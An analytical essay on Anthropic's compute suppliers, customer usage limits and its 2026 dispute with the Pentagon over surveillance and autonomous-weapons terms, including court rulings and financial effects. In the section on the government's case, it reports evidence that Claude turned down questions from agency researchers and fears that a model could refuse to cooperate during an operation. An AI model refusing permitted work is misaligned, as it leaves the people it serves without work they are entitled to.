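Anthropic has not published what it costs to run Claude on several kinds of chip, but in September 2025 it described three faults that had made Claude's answers worse over the previous weeks. One affected only TPUs. A model chooses each piece of text by ranking candidates by probability, and a mismatch between 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic could make the chip drop the most likely one. An earlier workaround had hidden a second problem, in which a fast method for finding the top candidates sometimes returned the wrong ones. Anthropic replaced that method with an exact but slightly less efficient one. Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese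 characters into answers to English questions. Because the symptoms differed between platforms, engineers took weeks to separate the causes.

Anthropic has to repeat its checks on every platform for each new version of Claude.

Supporting the extra platforms is still probably a small expense for a company of Anthropic's size. Its compute and infrastructure bill was $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, or about $17.9 billion a year. If the work took 500 engineers at $1 million a year each (both figures are invented), it would add $500 million, less than 3 per cent of the compute bill. A slightly better price from one supplier would cover that. A laboratory that spent $50 million a year on compute could not spread the cost as widely, which is one reason small developers tend to stay on one platform.

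Because Anthropic has paid this cost, it can also reroute in the way Tomlin described. When demand exceeds its long-term capacity, it buys short-term compute at a higher price, and it can use whatever kind of chip is available.

### Limits on customers

Adding suppliers did not end the shortage. Anthropic told investors that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute." In July 2025 it announced weekly limits on Claude use, which it expected to affect fewer than 5 per cent of subscribers, and in March 2026 it tightened limits at busy times. It raised the limits for Claude Code in May, when it announced its first SpaceX deal.

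Anthropic partly chose these limits. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on compute for serving customers in the first half of 2026 and at least $5.93 billion on training, research and its own use of Claude. It earned $16.29 billion in revenue, or nearly $7 per dollar spent on serving. Moving some chips from research to customers could have brought in more money immediately, though much less than $7 per dollar, because the heaviest subscribers pay a fixed monthly price. Tencent made the same choice when it kept scarce chips for its own models and gave up cloud sales.

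So Anthropic diversified its supply and absorbed the rest of the shortage by limiting how much customers could use Claude. Having many suppliers adds capacity more than it protects against losing one, because Anthropic has no idle chips. If one supplier failed, Claude would keep running, but Anthropic would have to tighten the limits or train less.

OpenAI also diversified its suppliers, but it started with only one, Microsoft, which became its exclusive cloud provider in 2019. In January 2025 the companies replaced that exclusivity with a right of first refusal, which let Microsoft match other offers for new capacity. Microsoft gave up this right in October 2025, when OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of its cloud services. By the end of that year OpenAI had also turned to Oracle, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon, whose contract alone was worth $38 billion over seven years. Most of this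 capacity used Nvidia chips, so OpenAI diversified its cloud providers sooner than its hardware, although it also ordered chips from AMD and began designing its own with Broadcom. Both companies diversified because they needed more compute than one supplier could deliver and wanted some bargaining power over their existing suppliers, not because export controls forced them to.

### What the Pentagon wanted

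Anthropic began working with the American military in June 2024 and says it was the first leading developer to put models on the government's classified networks. In July 2025 it signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. AiSeek's *Anthropic Seeks En Banc Review* (2026) gives the same figure.

The dispute began when the department sought to use Claude for "all lawful uses", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Anthropic objected to two of these uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. It argued that mass surveillance of Americans violates fundamental rights, and that today's models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and would endanger soldiers and civilians if used in them.

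The department's spokesman said the department had no interest in either use. The disagreement was therefore about who decides, and it mattered most where the law allows something that Anthropic's terms forbid. American agencies can, for example, buy commercial records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed out that AI could assemble such records into detailed pictures of people's lives on a very large scale. The department's weapons policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not ban autonomy, and the department can change it.

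The government had a serious case. Elected officials, Congress and the courts already decide what the military may do, and a supplier with its own veto isn't accountable to the people affected. Commanders also need to know that a tool will work. The law firm Steptoe explains in *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) that, according to the government's evidence, Claude had turned down questions from one agency's researchers, and Anthropic had said that a possible operation would breach its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation.

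Anthropic argues that a company may decide what it sells, and that a customer who dislikes the terms can buy elsewhere. The government responds that Claude can also reach the Pentagon inside a contractor's product, so cancelling one contract would not remove it. That is a good reason to exclude Claude from particular military systems, but a weaker reason to label the company a risk to national security. Anthropic called that step legally unsound and a dangerous precedent for any American company that negotiates with the government.

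### What rival developers accepted

Elon Musk's xAI had already accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work when Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon failed. OpenAI announced its own agreement within a day.

The part of the contract that OpenAI published let the department use the company's models for all lawful purposes. Its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons rested largely on existing law and department policy. After criticism, OpenAI added wording against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. It also argued that it kept practical control by running the models in the cloud with its own safeguards. Google later signed a classified agreement on similar terms, according to press reports.

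OpenAI and Anthropic named nearly the same two dangers. OpenAI was willing to rely mainly on the law, its own technical safeguards and the department's assurances, while Anthropic wanted a contractual limit that would apply even where the law did not require one. The protection OpenAI's version gives depends on how the department interprets it in classified work, which outsiders cannot observe.

### The designation and the two court rulings

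On 27 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth also wrote that no company doing business with the military could do any commercial business with Anthropic.

That version would have been far more damaging than losing a contract, because it could have cut off Anthropic's access to chips. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all work for the military, and Amazon and Google supplied much of Anthropic's compute.

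Anthropic replied the same day, saying that Hegseth had no legal power to go that far. The formal letter arrived on 4 March. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the letter applied only to customers' use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department, and that the vast majority of customers were unaffected.

The department used two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. The comparison below draws on Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

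| | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" who may compromise a national security system | "Any person" who may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product or its data |
| Court | Federal district court, Northern California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the government, by two votes to one |
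| Position in late November | Permanent injunction against the designation | In force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* that the California judge found no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation". In the judge's view, the government had punished Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy.

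The appeals court in Washington accepted that Anthropic had no hostile motive but held that FASCSA does not require one. It concluded that Claude's training could constrain military operations even if Anthropic had no access to the model after delivery. The judges also found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy. The department had skipped steps the law requires before an exclusion, but the court treated this as harmless error.

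Some of the government's evidence was weaker than the result suggests. In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. Anthropic had also resolved the refusals that the court cited. In dissent, Judge Henderson read FASCSA as requiring the same malicious intent as the other law.

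The rulings conflict less than the headlines implied, because the laws define the risk differently. But winning on one law is not enough for Anthropic, because the FASCSA designation lets the department exclude Claude from its contracts and from subcontractors' work on them. According to Mondaq, a contractor has to remove Claude only when a contracting officer directs it to in writing, and may keep using it for other customers. The department had set a deadline of 30 September for ending all activities involving Anthropic.

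On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). A week later 17 former national security officials supported the request. They argued that Hegseth had announced his decision first and supplied the reasons afterwards, since his formal determination came four days later. A think-tank aligned with Trump supported the Pentagon, and on 18 November the administration urged the court to refuse, saying that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

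The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings in the executive's favour. A rehearing would not by itself lift the designation.

### What the dispute cost

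The direct loss was small. The $200 million contract ran for two years, so it was worth at most about $100 million a year. Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). If the fourth quarter only matches the third, revenue for the year will be about $50 billion, and the contract's annual value would be 0.2 per cent of that. Anthropic's refusal to serve Chinese-controlled companies probably cost it more.

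Losses among other customers are much harder to estimate. In March Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, told the court that the government's actions could reduce 2026 revenue by multiple billions of dollars if customers interpreted them as broadly as possible. Anthropic was seeking an injunction, so he had reason to describe the worst case. A loss of $3 billion, for example, would be about 6 per cent of the year's revenue.

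The accounts show no effect that large. Revenue rose from roughly $4.8 billion in the first quarter to $11.5 billion in the second, immediately after the designation. Growth slowed to about 45 per cent in the third quarter, but the commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes this to stronger competition and customers' complaints about particular Claude models. Anthropic might still have grown faster without the dispute.

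The compute shortage probably made the dispute less costly for Anthropic. A company with idle capacity loses all the revenue from a departing customer, but Anthropic had more demand than it could serve. When a bank or a software company left, Anthropic could give the same chips to customers who were waiting. Its loss would then be limited to any difference in price and the business the departing customer would have brought in later years. Classified work is an exception because it runs on separate systems that Anthropic cannot simply offer to the public.

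The remaining risk is to future sales. Contractors may avoid Claude even where the order allows it, because keeping it out of military work takes effort and a mistake could breach a contract. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned that the government's attitude could hurt its relations with customers, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026). Investors did not seem to mind, paying $83 a share in November with the designation in force. The shares opened at $111.50, valuing the company at around $2 trillion.

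### Why Anthropic kept the limits

Anthropic says it refused on principle, and the timing supports this. It refused on 27 February, when Hegseth was threatening to cut it off from every military contractor and before it knew how narrow the formal order would be. Its lawyers may have been confident that the threat would fail in court, but a company that cared only about revenue would have had good reason to avoid the risk.

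The principle was narrow, however. Anthropic objected to two uses that the department said it did not want, and was willing to support many others. Its objection to autonomous weapons also rests on the reliability of current models, so Anthropic could drop it as models improve. There are also limits to what the company will give up for safety. According to thezvi's reading of the S-1, it will not slow its development of more powerful models unless the rest of the industry does too. Slowing down alone would cost it far more than losing the Pentagon's business did.

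Concern for its reputation would have led Anthropic to the same decision. The company presents itself to customers and recruits as the careful developer, and a public retreat under threat would have damaged that image more than never having set the limits. The Claude app reached the top of Apple's American download chart the day after the announcement, which suggests that some consumers approved. There is no similar evidence about staff, because Anthropic does not publish how many people leave or why. The effect on business customers may have been negative, as the warning in the prospectus implies. It is hard to separate reputation from principle as a motive, because a company known for its principles gains from keeping them.

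Fast growth made the refusal affordable, but it cannot explain the decision alone. Google is much richer than Anthropic and could have given up a Pentagon contract with little effect on its finances, yet it reportedly accepted terms close to those that Anthropic rejected. Growth matters more to how long Anthropic could have kept its position. If the same dispute had come in 2024, when Anthropic's revenue was a small fraction of its present level, losing a few frightened customers could have threatened its ability to pay for the next model.

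The evidence best fits the view that Anthropic set the limits for its own reasons and then found that they did it little harm. It does not show what Anthropic would do if they did it a lot of harm.

Its compute contracts make that question more pressing. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver everything, while Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter was about $67 billion. Most of these contracts require payment whether or not Anthropic uses the chips. If it has more compute than it can sell, losing a market will no longer free chips that other customers need, and its bill for compute will stay the same.

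Anthropic has protection against a sudden loss. By thezvi's count, it had $131 billion on hand before the share sale, which raised about $79 billion more, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Together, these sums would pay for the five contracts for about two years without any revenue. New shareholders could not easily force a change of policy either, because a company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Amodei promised on the first day of trading that Anthropic would not bend to business or political pressure. He and the other founders have the votes to keep that promise, but the cost of doing so now depends on how many customers they can find for the chips they have ordered.
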